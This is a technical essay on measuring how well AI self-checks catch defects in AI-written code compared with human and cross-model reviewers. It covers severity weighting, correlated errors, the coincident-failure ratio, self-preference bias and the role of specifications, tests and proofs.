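Whether the self-check does less harm than the typical reviewer depends on how much worse a severe defect is than an ordinary one. Suppose one severe defect does as much harm as *w* ordinary ones. The harm from each checker's misses, measured in ordinary defects, is then:

- Self-check: 165 + 35*w*
- Typical reviewer: 235 + 15*w*

The two are equal when 20*w* = 70, so *w* = 3.5. Above that, the self-check does more harm even though it misses fewer defects.

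| Weight of a severe defect | Self-check | Typical reviewer | Expert reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 250 | 100 |
| 3.5 | 287.5 | 287.5 | 112.5 |
| 10 | 515 | 385 | 145 |
| 50 | 1,915 | 985 | 345 |

The expert misses the fewest defects of both kinds, and so does the least harm however the two kinds are weighted. The weights matter only when one checker is better on some kinds and worse on others.

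Such weights can be criticized as arbitrary. Nobody can prove that a severe defect is worth ten ordinary ones rather than twenty, and someone who wants the self-check to pass could choose a weight of 3. But using a bare miss rate also means choosing weights, because it gives every defect a weight of 1, which few people would defend.

The team also only has to decide whether a severe defect is worse than 3.5 ordinary ones, not set an exact weight. People who disagree about whether the weight should be 10 or 50 can agree on that. Records of past incidents can help. If an ordinary defect takes two hours to fix on average and a severe one takes 40, the weight is at least 20 before counting any harm to users.

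The objection is stronger against the line between severe and ordinary. Suppose the team took ten severe defects that the self-check missed and the typical reviewer caught, and relabelled them as ordinary. The self-check would then have missed 175 ordinary and 25 severe defects, and the break-even weight would rise from 3.5 to 6. The team should therefore write down its definition of "severe", with examples, before anyone sees the results, and check whether a slightly different definition would change the decision.

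If the counts come from a test, they are also subject to chance. If the self-check and the reviewer missed no severe defects in common, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 20 would run from about 6 to 34. Even if the difference in ordinary defects were exact, the break-even weight could be anywhere from about 2 to 11. A team that considers a severe defect 20 times as bad as an ordinary one could still be fairly confident that the self-check does more harm, but a team that considers it 5 times as bad could not.

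### What human reviewers miss

Much of the research on human code review is about what reviewers write, which is a poor guide to what they miss. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, cites a study by Bacchelli and Bird in which style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent dominated the comments. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research at Microsoft in which only 15% of comments pointed to potential defects. But small improvements are usually easier to find than bugs because there are more of them. If a change contained one bug and 20 badly chosen names, and a reviewer caught everything, fewer than 5% of the comments would be about the bug.

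*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* also cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved code. This figure is more worrying, but it is a share of reviews, not of bugs, so a team can't compare it with a self-check's miss rate. It also doesn't show which bugs got through.

An experiment with planted defects is more informative. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail. Participants readily identified the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%).

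The success rate on silent defects ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, which involved adding up approved, refunded and cancelled charges. It also rose with experience, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though the advanced group had only seven people. Participants did not seem to know when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place and gave a confidence rating, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5.

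The participants were mostly programmers of intermediate skill in a laboratory, so their 61% miss rate is not a baseline for a professional team. But a profile should record how easily each kind of error can be detected later, because people did worst on the defects that the automatic checks also missed, and those are the ones a team most needs a reviewer to catch. A self-check that mainly catches what the tests would catch anyway adds little, even if its overall miss rate is low.

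### What AI reviewers miss

The best evidence on where AI code review fails comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark that Yang, He and colleagues built from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Its public part has 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of them before developers merged the change, and the other half were found after the merge. Its answer key is therefore broader than c-CRAB's, which came only from review comments.

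The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, then had AI agents review the request with access to the surrounding code but no hint that it contained a bug. A bug counted as found if at least two of three AI judges agreed that one of the agent's top five comments identified it. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier.

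Yang, He and colleagues then estimated how the chance of finding a bug varied with characteristics of the bug and the change, holding other factors constant. The table converts their odds ratios into effects on an agent's chance of finding a bug, starting from 50%.

| Condition | Odds ratio | Chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.62 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
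| The change mixes several types of edit | 0.80 | 44% |
| The change is larger by one standard deviation | 0.59 | 37% |
| The change is itself a bug fix | 0.52 | 34% |
| The bug affects usability, not basic function | 0.45 | 31% |

These conditions help explain why the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 bugs from two large private code bases at one company. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. A public benchmark score may therefore not apply to a team's large private code base.

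The agents usually looked in the right place. Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. The models sometimes trusted the code's author too readily. In one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both described what the author meant the code to do.

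In CRBugBench, agents found severe bugs more easily than minor ones. This is the reverse of the invented example, in which the self-check does badly on severe defects. Compared with the agents, human reviewers did relatively better on maintainability problems and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. On this evidence, comparing error profiles might well favour the AI.

But the way the researchers collected the bugs may explain some of that difference. A bug that reviewers missed could enter the benchmark only if someone later reported and fixed it, which is more likely when the bug is severe. The benchmark therefore leaves out minor bugs that reviewers missed and nobody reported, which makes people look better at catching minor bugs, relative to severe ones, than they really are.

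The paper's overall figure of 50% for human reviewers follows from taking half the bugs from each source, so it isn't a measured baseline either. Its estimate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs depends on the same split, since it is the half that people caught plus the 64.2% of the other half that Claude Opus 5 found.

Sorting errors by severity alone also hides some weaknesses. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 security flaws that developers had merged into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. On average, they found nearly three-quarters of the memory-safety flaws (errors in how a program uses memory) but only about half of the logic errors. Logic errors also made up most of the 23 flaws that all eight models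 missed. The models' success rate fell from about 70% for flaws involving one file to under 40% for those involving five or more.

In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left the program pointing to memory that it would later free. Four models reported that the program would never free the memory, which is almost the opposite. A wrong diagnosis may still stop a change and make a person look at it. But if a developer or an AI agent fixes only the problem described, the real flaw stays. A profile should list such cases separately from defects that the checker never flagged.

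An audit of AI peer review, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026), found even larger gaps between kinds of error. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, after confirming that a reader could detect each one. Two AI models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's numbers, claims and figures.

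With the ordinary instructions, Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08. Qwen2.5-VL found 28% at best. Neither model found a single reversed trend, such as a sentence stating that accuracy falls when the paper's tables show it rising. Reversed trends are among the most serious errors because they can overturn a paper's conclusion, but the average of 12.1% doesn't show that both models missed all of them.

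Both models are much weaker than today's best, so current systems would probably find more of the planted errors. Alharbi also did not ask people to look for them, so the audit can't show whether human peer reviewers would have done better. Those reviewers may miss many such errors too.

### Why findings and adoption rates are poor substitutes

The number of issues a checker raises can be misleading, and so can the number of its suggestions that developers accept. Teams may be tempted to use these counts because a profile takes work to produce.

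Yang, He and colleagues cite the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as evidence that AI-written reviews help people find more minor issues but not more severe ones. The original study supports this, with some qualifications. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review reported an average of 11.8 issues per program, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone. Yet the median review in both groups found half of the planted issues. ChatGPT's reviews had found 42% of them, and the developers added few more. One bug that ChatGPT missed made a converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

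The "severe" issues in this study were the planted ones, which two outside developers rated 2.2 out of 3 for severity on average, compared with 1.6 for ChatGPT's additional findings. Most of the planted issues were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, rather than bugs that would harm users. Each group had only 24 reviews, too few to rule out a modest difference, and the AI was GPT-4. The experiment is good evidence that a longer list of findings need not contain more of the important ones, but weak evidence about whether current AI helps people find dangerous bugs.

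People and AI also comment on different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and 2025. More than 95% of the AI agents' opening comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. About half of people's comments suggested improvements, but people also discussed tests, explained how the project worked and asked what the author intended. Such questions made up 31% of their comments on human-written code. A test that counts only flagged defects does not count a question about why a developer removed a safeguard, even if the answer reveals a bug.

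Some comments included replacement code that the developer could adopt directly.

| Type of suggestion | From people | Adopted | From AI agents | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defect | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |
| All types | 25,673 | 56.5% | 88,011 | 16.6% |

Developers adopted a far higher share of the suggestions from people than of those from AI agents, but they adopted about 14,500 from each. Of the suggestions about defects, they adopted about 5,500 from AI agents and 330 from people.

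Neither the rate nor the number measures correctness. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if developers changed the line to something closer to the suggested code, kept that change and merged the pull request. If an AI found a real bug and the developer fixed it another way, the suggestion counted as unadopted. The researchers looked at 383 unadopted AI suggestions from conversations in which someone had responded. The AI was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem differently. In others, the developer planned to deal with the problem later or preferred a different style.

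If 24.0% of all unadopted AI suggestions had led to a different fix, that 24.0% would make up 20% of all the AI's suggestions, more than the 16.6% that developers adopted. This is only a rough guide, because at least 85% of the conversations that an AI agent started got no reply, and nobody knows how many of the unanswered comments were right.

Developers can also adopt bad suggestions, for example by accepting a plausible fix without testing it. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions increased the code's size and complexity more than adopted human ones did. A checker could have a high adoption rate if it corrected spelling mistakes but missed every security hole. Review speed is no better a measure. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a study of 1.02 million pull requests, found that reviews involving AI agents often reached decisions sooner but were not of higher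 quality.

### Wrongful rejection of sound code

A profile should cover false alarms as well as misses, because acting on a false alarm can damage correct code. In one conversation that Zhong and colleagues examined, an AI agent warned that a missing prefix would stop the program from building, and a developer replied that the build was fine.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured such mistakes by asking five models to judge, without running the code, whether short programs met their written requirements. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct and a buggy program. The researchers tried three sets of instructions, which asked for a verdict alone, with an explanation, or with an explanation and a fix.

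| GPT-4o on the HumanEval tasks | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 26.2% |
| Verdict and explanation | 58.5% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix made GPT-4o catch four more buggy programs but reject 77 more correct ones. Other models changed less, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejections of correct programs rising from 26.2% to 36.0% on the same tasks. Jin and Chen call these rejections "false negatives", a term that many other studies use for missed defects, so anyone comparing results needs to check the definition.

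The models often gave confident but mistaken reasons. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting a correct program, 48.2% claimed its logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on requirements the task did not contain. These errors are more dangerous than complaints about style, because a developer who believes them will change what the program does.

The rates themselves overstate how often current models raise false alarms. Farrag's corrected rates for newer models are 3.7% when the model gives only a verdict and 5.9% when it also gives an explanation and a fix. At those rates, a model would wrongly flag about 350 and 560, respectively, of the running example's 9,500 sound changes.

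The harm from those false alarms depends on who acts on them. A person who reads one and dismisses it loses a few minutes. If the AI that wrote the code also responds to the self-check, it may rewrite all 560 sound changes. If 5% of those rewrites introduced a defect, the same rate as in the original work, there would be 28 new defects, and the self-check would miss about 11 of them at its usual miss rate. A team can guard against this by running the original code and the proposed fix through the same tests before accepting the fix, as Jin and Chen recommend. It should also record how many false alarms led to a harmful change, and count any resulting defects against the self-check.

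## Measuring whether an AI misses its own errors

A model checking its own work may find nearly all the defects that a team plants and still miss many that it made itself, because whatever led it to write a defect can also lead it to accept that defect. A team therefore needs to measure the miss rate on both kinds of defect.

### The escape formula

For any change x, let b(x) be the chance that the author introduces a defect and t(x) the chance that the checker misses that defect. If the two are independent for that particular change, a defect escapes with probability b(x)t(x). The escape rate is the average of this product over all changes, written E[bt]. The covariance of b and t is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

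escape rate = E[bt] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b,t)

E[b]E[t] is the prediction a team gets by multiplying the author's error rate by the checker's miss rate. The covariance is the error in that prediction. It is positive when the checker tends to be weak on the changes where the author tends to err, and negative when the checker tends to be strong there. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the formula to software that AI models write, defend and test.

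In the running example, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 changes are hard and the rest are easy.

| Changes | Number | Defects the AI makes | Self-check's miss rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,000 | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| Easy | 9,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 40% | 200 |

The AI makes defects in 5% of changes, so E[b] is 5%. E[t], the average chance that the self-check misses a defect in a randomly picked change, is only 15% because nine in ten changes are easy. Multiplying the two gives 0.75%, or 75 escaped errors in 10,000 changes. The actual number is 200. The other 125 come from the covariance between b and t, which is positive because most of the AI's defects are in the hard changes, where the self-check is weakest.

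The formula assumes that, for a given change, the checker's chance of missing a defect does not depend on how the author came to introduce it. A self-check in the same session can break this assumption because the checker's input still contains the author's mistaken reasoning. More errors may then escape than the formula predicts, even if the covariance is correct.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

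The theory comes from engineers who wanted to make software more reliable by running several versions of a program and comparing their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how often such versions fail together. They expected joint failures because some inputs are hard for everyone.

Suppose that all the versions come from the same pool of programmers, and that a version picked at random has a chance θ(x) of failing on input x. Two versions then both fail with probability θ(x)², and the formula becomes:

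E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two programmers working independently will therefore write programs that fail together more often than they would by chance. An author and a checker have different functions, b and t, but Ghanem points out that the covariance of b and t is at least zero if both rise with the same underlying difficulty.

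Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered versions developed by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard under one method may be easy under another, so the covariance can be zero or negative. Suppose another checker also has an average miss rate of 15%, but misses 6% of defects in hard changes and 16% in easy ones. Paired with the same AI author, it would let through 18 defects in hard changes and 32 in easy ones. The total of 50 is fewer than the 75 expected under independence, and a quarter of what the self-check lets through with the same average miss rate.

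Diversity of this kind is hard to guarantee in advance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and concluded that diverse versions bring some gain in reliability, but that nobody can assume they fail independently. Engineers have to assess how dependent the versions are.

### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes measuring a checker's independence from the author with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the checker's miss rate on the author's own errors divided by its miss rate on independently seeded ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A higher ratio means the checker misses the author's errors more often than seeded ones, and a lower ratio means it misses them less often.

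Suppose an AI's work contains 500 defects and its self-check misses 40% of them, so 200 escape. An expert would let through 100. A team that doesn't know the 40% figure seeds defects in randomly chosen changes and finds that the self-check misses 15% of those. The team therefore predicts that only 75 of the AI's own defects will escape, and wrongly concludes that the self-check beats the expert. The self-check's miss rate is about 2.7 times as high for the AI's own defects as for the seeded ones (40 / 15).

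Estimating the ratio precisely takes a fairly large sample. If the team tests the self-check on 200 defects of each kind, and it misses 80 of the AI's own errors and 30 of the other kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.9. With 40 of each kind, and 16 and 6 missed, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.1. From the smaller sample, the team could conclude that the self-check does worse on the AI's own errors, but not whether it does slightly worse or several times worse.

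Defects the author made are also harder to collect than seeded ones. An answer key built with the same model's help tends to leave out the same defects the model misses, which makes the measured ratio too low. A strong model may make too few errors to measure. In the experiment by Sion and April, every final program was correct, so they could test detection only on seeded defects.

### Separating hard defects from shared blind spots

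A ratio of 2.7 does not prove that the AI is worse at finding its own errors than equally hard seeded ones. In the table, the self-check does equally well on seeded defects and the AI's own defects within each kind of change. Its overall miss rates differ only because 60% of the AI's defects are in hard changes, compared with 10% of the seeded ones.

The choice of seeded defects can greatly change the result. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in small Python functions and asked AI models to review the code without a specification. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. In another set, it never noticed that a function interpolated interest rates in a straight line when the market convention is to interpolate their logarithms. Zietsman designed these tiny tests to look for blind spots, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary code. But a team that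 seeded only textbook bugs would get a very low miss rate, and therefore a very high ratio, whatever model had written the code.

The simplest control is to match the seeded defects to the AI's own by kind, severity and the sort of change they appear in. In the example, if the team put 60% of its seeded defects in hard changes, the AI would also miss 40% of the seeded defects, and the ratio would fall to 1. The team could also use real defects that people or other models made on the same tasks, which are likely to be more natural than seeded ones.

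Another control is to give both sets of defects to a checker that did not write the code. Suppose the expert, who misses 20% of the AI's defects, misses 10% of the seeded ones. The expert's ratio is then 2, which suggests that the AI's defects are harder to find. Dividing the self-check's 2.7 by 2 leaves a factor of about 1.3 that difficulty does not explain. If the expert instead missed 20% of both, the whole 2.7 would remain. Code that is hard for an expert may not be hard for a model, so using several such checkers, including at least one other model, is better.

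Some excess is likely even with good controls, because models often revise their work before they finish it. Revision removes the errors that a model can easily recognise, so the ones left are those it failed to notice at least once.

Two hundred errors escape whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the defects are hard for everyone to find, the team needs a more skilled checker, better tests or smaller changes. If the model is especially likely to miss its own errors, an equally skilled checker that misses different errors would help.

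### Human and AI programs that fail together

In the classic test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

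Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these 48 programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

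Changing the language or the agent system did not remove the problem. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, giving each of those pairs an error correlation (phi) of 1. Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger.

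Combining programs still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and took the majority answer. Of these groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. That drop exaggerates the usual benefit, because one bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average for single programs is about 173. Voting works very well against one bad program, but it cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share.

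These experiments measure whether programs fail together, not whether reviewers miss defects. They are still relevant to self-checks, because a model that would compute the wrong circle may well accept code that does the same. Both experiments used the same small specification, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other software.

### Errors that models share

Other studies compare models' answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with a shared provider or architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared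 neither. Goel and colleagues (2025), whose work Ghanem summarises, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance and also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

This weakens a common safeguard. Under engineering standards for independent verification, the checker should have separate technical staff, management and funding. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all these conditions while using the same model, or different models trained on much of the same public code.

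Even so, different models do not share all their errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B did this, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Sharing a consistent error is a stricter condition than both models being wrong, and these models are much weaker than today's, so the finding does not contradict Kim and colleagues' results. But it suggests that another model can sometimes catch an error that the first would repeat indefinitely.

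Tan and colleagues also asked models to judge their own answers. The models were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the errors were consistent across samples, with AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 lower than when the errors varied. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones. Repeating a self-check may therefore catch occasional errors, but it is much less likely to catch consistent ones.

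A team might hope to avoid shared errors by pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families. They presented pairs of models with fixed claims and measured how often both accepted the same false one. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation φ, the rate of shared acceptance is:

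shared acceptance = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This has the same structure as the escape formula, with one term for independent errors and one for correlated errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the models' verdicts were read another way, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

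The formula explains why the benefit is so small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 9.8% of them, and with 0.26, about 8.2%. If the model from the other family is slightly less accurate and accepts 25%, the figure rises to 9.5%, and most of the gain from diversity is lost.

Shared acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs and datasets, a much wider spread than the average difference between same-family and mixed pairs, so a team would do better to measure the pair it plans to use than to choose by family. This evidence is limited in an important way, because Gorbett and colleagues based the family comparison on simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, not on written reviews, and the models judged fixed claims instead of each other's work. They note that errors may be more correlated when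 a model judges text that another model generated.

The study also gives a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. It presents models with each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

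### Whether models favour their own work

A model might also be lenient towards its own work because it prefers that work, a tendency known as self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 20 models. The researchers paired answers that had received almost equal scores from two other models. They then measured how often each judge chose its own answer, and subtracted a baseline from pairs that did not include the judge's work. More capable models were not reliably less biased, and some were more biased. Having judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

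A model's apparent preference for its own work may be a preference for a style. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found that five models performed close to chance when asked whether a single piece of code was theirs, with balanced accuracy of 49–58%. When choosing between two solutions, most models tended to claim the longer and better documented one as their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solutions, but the preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and type annotations and renamed local variables.

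Preferring one of two acceptable answers is different from missing a defect. A model may rate its own style higher and still detect that its program crashes. Removing stylistic differences could make comparisons fairer, but it would not help a model catch errors caused by misunderstanding the task.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) came closer to testing self-review. Guey and Bougault had models write texts under rules that a program can check, such as using only capital letters. For each of 85 texts that broke a rule, they found an edit that fixed it, then asked the model that wrote the text and models from other families whether they would accept the edit. The models that wrote the texts rejected 15.3% of the edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence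 interval for the writers' rejection rate ran from 12.9 points lower than the other models' rate to 2.7 points higher).

The models that made the mistakes therefore showed no sign of defending them. However, the comparison models varied greatly in strictness, with rejection rates from 8.8% to 43.6%, which could have hidden a modest bias. All the models were small or mid-range. More importantly, the experiment supplied the correction, and a model may readily accept a fix to an error it would never have found by itself.

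This fits with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models overrated bad patches they had just written. Those models had to decide whether anything was wrong, whereas Guey and Bougault's only had to assess a specific change. A team that wants to rely on a self-check should measure whether the model can notice an error on its own, because nobody will be there to point it out.

### When coding models review their own and each other's programs

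*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reviews of their own code with their reviews of another model's code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and then reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and had to return a final program. The study used hidden tests to check whether the drafts and final programs were correct.

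| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5's self-review raised its pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5%, so a model can fix many of its own errors. Claude's review raised it further, to 89.7%. For Claude's drafts, self-review left the pass rate at 91.4%, and GPT-5.5's review lowered it to 82.8% by breaking 13 working programs.

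These figures also show how misleading an uncontrolled ratio can be. Claude failed to fix 70% of its own failing drafts but only 21% of GPT-5.5's, a ratio of 3.3. GPT-5.5 failed to fix 36% of its own and 70% of Claude's, a ratio of 0.5. Perhaps Claude left fewer errors, and those were hard for both models to fix. That would explain both ratios more simply than Claude being blind to its own errors and GPT-5.5 being unusually alert to its own.

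GPT-5.5 and Claude both reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, so they faced the same difficulty, and GPT-5.5 fixed five fewer programs than Claude. That could reflect a blind spot that affects both GPT-5.5's writing and its reviewing, Claude's greater skill, or chance. On Claude's drafts, the two reviewers fixed the same number of programs, but ten drafts are too few to support a conclusion. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting that had prevented the tests from reading the program. The study's design, in which every model reviews every author's work, is of more lasting interest than the pass rates because both models have successors.

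The results from Xiang and colleagues show that a weaker reviewer can do more harm than good, even if it is a different model from the one it reviews. The cross-model comparisons by Song and by Sion and April fit the same pattern. These experiments don't show that using a different model is useless, but the reviewer's skill explains much of the apparent benefit.

### What specifications, tests and proofs make independent

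Another way to lower the covariance is to base the check on something other than the model's judgement of the code. For some errors, this can be a specification, a test or a formal proof.

| Evidence | What no longer depends on the checker's judgement | What still does, if the same model produces the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The stated requirement | How to interpret it |
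| Test | Whether the program gives the expected output | Which cases to test, and what to expect |
| Static analyser (a program that searches code for known faults) | Whether the code matches a known fault pattern | Whether a warning matters |
| Formal proof | Whether the program satisfies a mathematical statement | Whether the statement expresses the requirement |

Suppose a specification says that customers may cancel within 14 days. The company means 14 days from delivery, but the model assumes 14 days from the order. The model writes code that counts from the order date, tests that expect it to, a formal statement with the same assumption, and a proof that the code satisfies that statement. The tests pass and the proof is valid because they rest on the same misreading as the code, but customers lose some of the time they are entitled to.

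Without a specification, the checker may have no rule to check the code against. In one of Zietsman's tests, four models reviewed code that broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and all four missed the error in every run. In code for aviation fuel reserves, Claude and a GPT model missed a wrong rule in every run, and Claude confidently described it as correct. Gemini caught the error every time. A different model can help if it happens to have learned the rule, but writing the rule down is more dependable. The original descriptions of some functions had stated the relevant rule, and Zietsman had to remove them to test review without a specification.

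Specifications help less when they are ambiguous. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, one condition about angles could be calculated in two ways, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results with the rounding tolerance the specification required. Some programs used a different calculation from the reference program.

Having a model write tests before it reads the code can expose such ambiguities. Sion and April had a fresh copy of the model write tests from the specification before giving it the code. These tests caught 90.6% of the seeded defects, compared with 85.1% for the original instance's tests. The fresh copy's output also included questions about some points that the researchers had deliberately left unclear, such as whether an empty payment key was valid. These points never came up when a copy read the code from the start, perhaps because the code already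 implemented one answer.

Independent tests can be wrong too. After correcting a fault in their test software, Sion and April found that the evidence from their most thorough same-model check would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Some tests checked for behaviour that the specification did not require. A team should let the author dispute a failed test, but must settle the dispute using something other than the author's opinion.

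The result of running a correct test doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Static analysers have the same advantage for the faults they can recognise. Ghanem argues that such tools can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover, so a team should calculate the coincident-failure ratio separately for each kind. For example, even if an analyser catches every memory error, that is no evidence about whether the self-check will notice a wrong refund.

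Tests also change which errors remain. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging a program with several versions makes it more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. In the running example, suppose tests catch all 200 defects in the easy changes. Escaped errors fall from 200 to 180, but the self-check now misses 60% of the defects that reach it, up from 40%. If the team kept using the old miss rate, it would overestimate the self-check.

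Formal proofs can go further than tests because they can cover every permitted input. A proof checker verifies each logical step, so it rejects a mistaken argument even if the model is confident in it. Verification can show only that a program meets its specification. The specification may still be wrong, and assumptions about the world outside the program, such as the accuracy of the recorded delivery date, may not hold in use. Sion and April distinguish these problems from errors in the program itself.

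The most useful safeguard for the cancellation rule is therefore an expected result that does not come from the model. One example from the company's records, with an order date, a delivery date and the correct deadline, would expose the mistake in the code, the tests and the formal statement.

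## Measuring whether people would miss the same errors

A second checker helps only by catching defects that the self-check missed. A person who is worse at reviewing overall may catch more of these than a second AI would, if the person's mistakes are less like the first model's. In the running example, the self-check misses 200 of the 500 defects. Suppose the team can add either a typical human reviewer, who misses 50% of all defects, or a second model, which misses 40%.

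| Added checker | Misses among the 200 the self-check missed | Misses among the 300 the self-check caught | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reviewer | 140 | 110 | 250 |
| Second model | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The second model does much better than the reviewer on the 300 defects that the self-check had already caught, but catching those again doesn't help. Of the other 200, the reviewer catches 60 and the second model only 40, so 140 go uncaught with the reviewer and 160 with the second model. If misses were independent, the reviewer would miss 100 of the 200 and the second model 80. A team that knew only the miss rates would therefore have wrongly chosen the second model.

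Phi measures this overlap. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the defects, and both miss a share p₁₂, then:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

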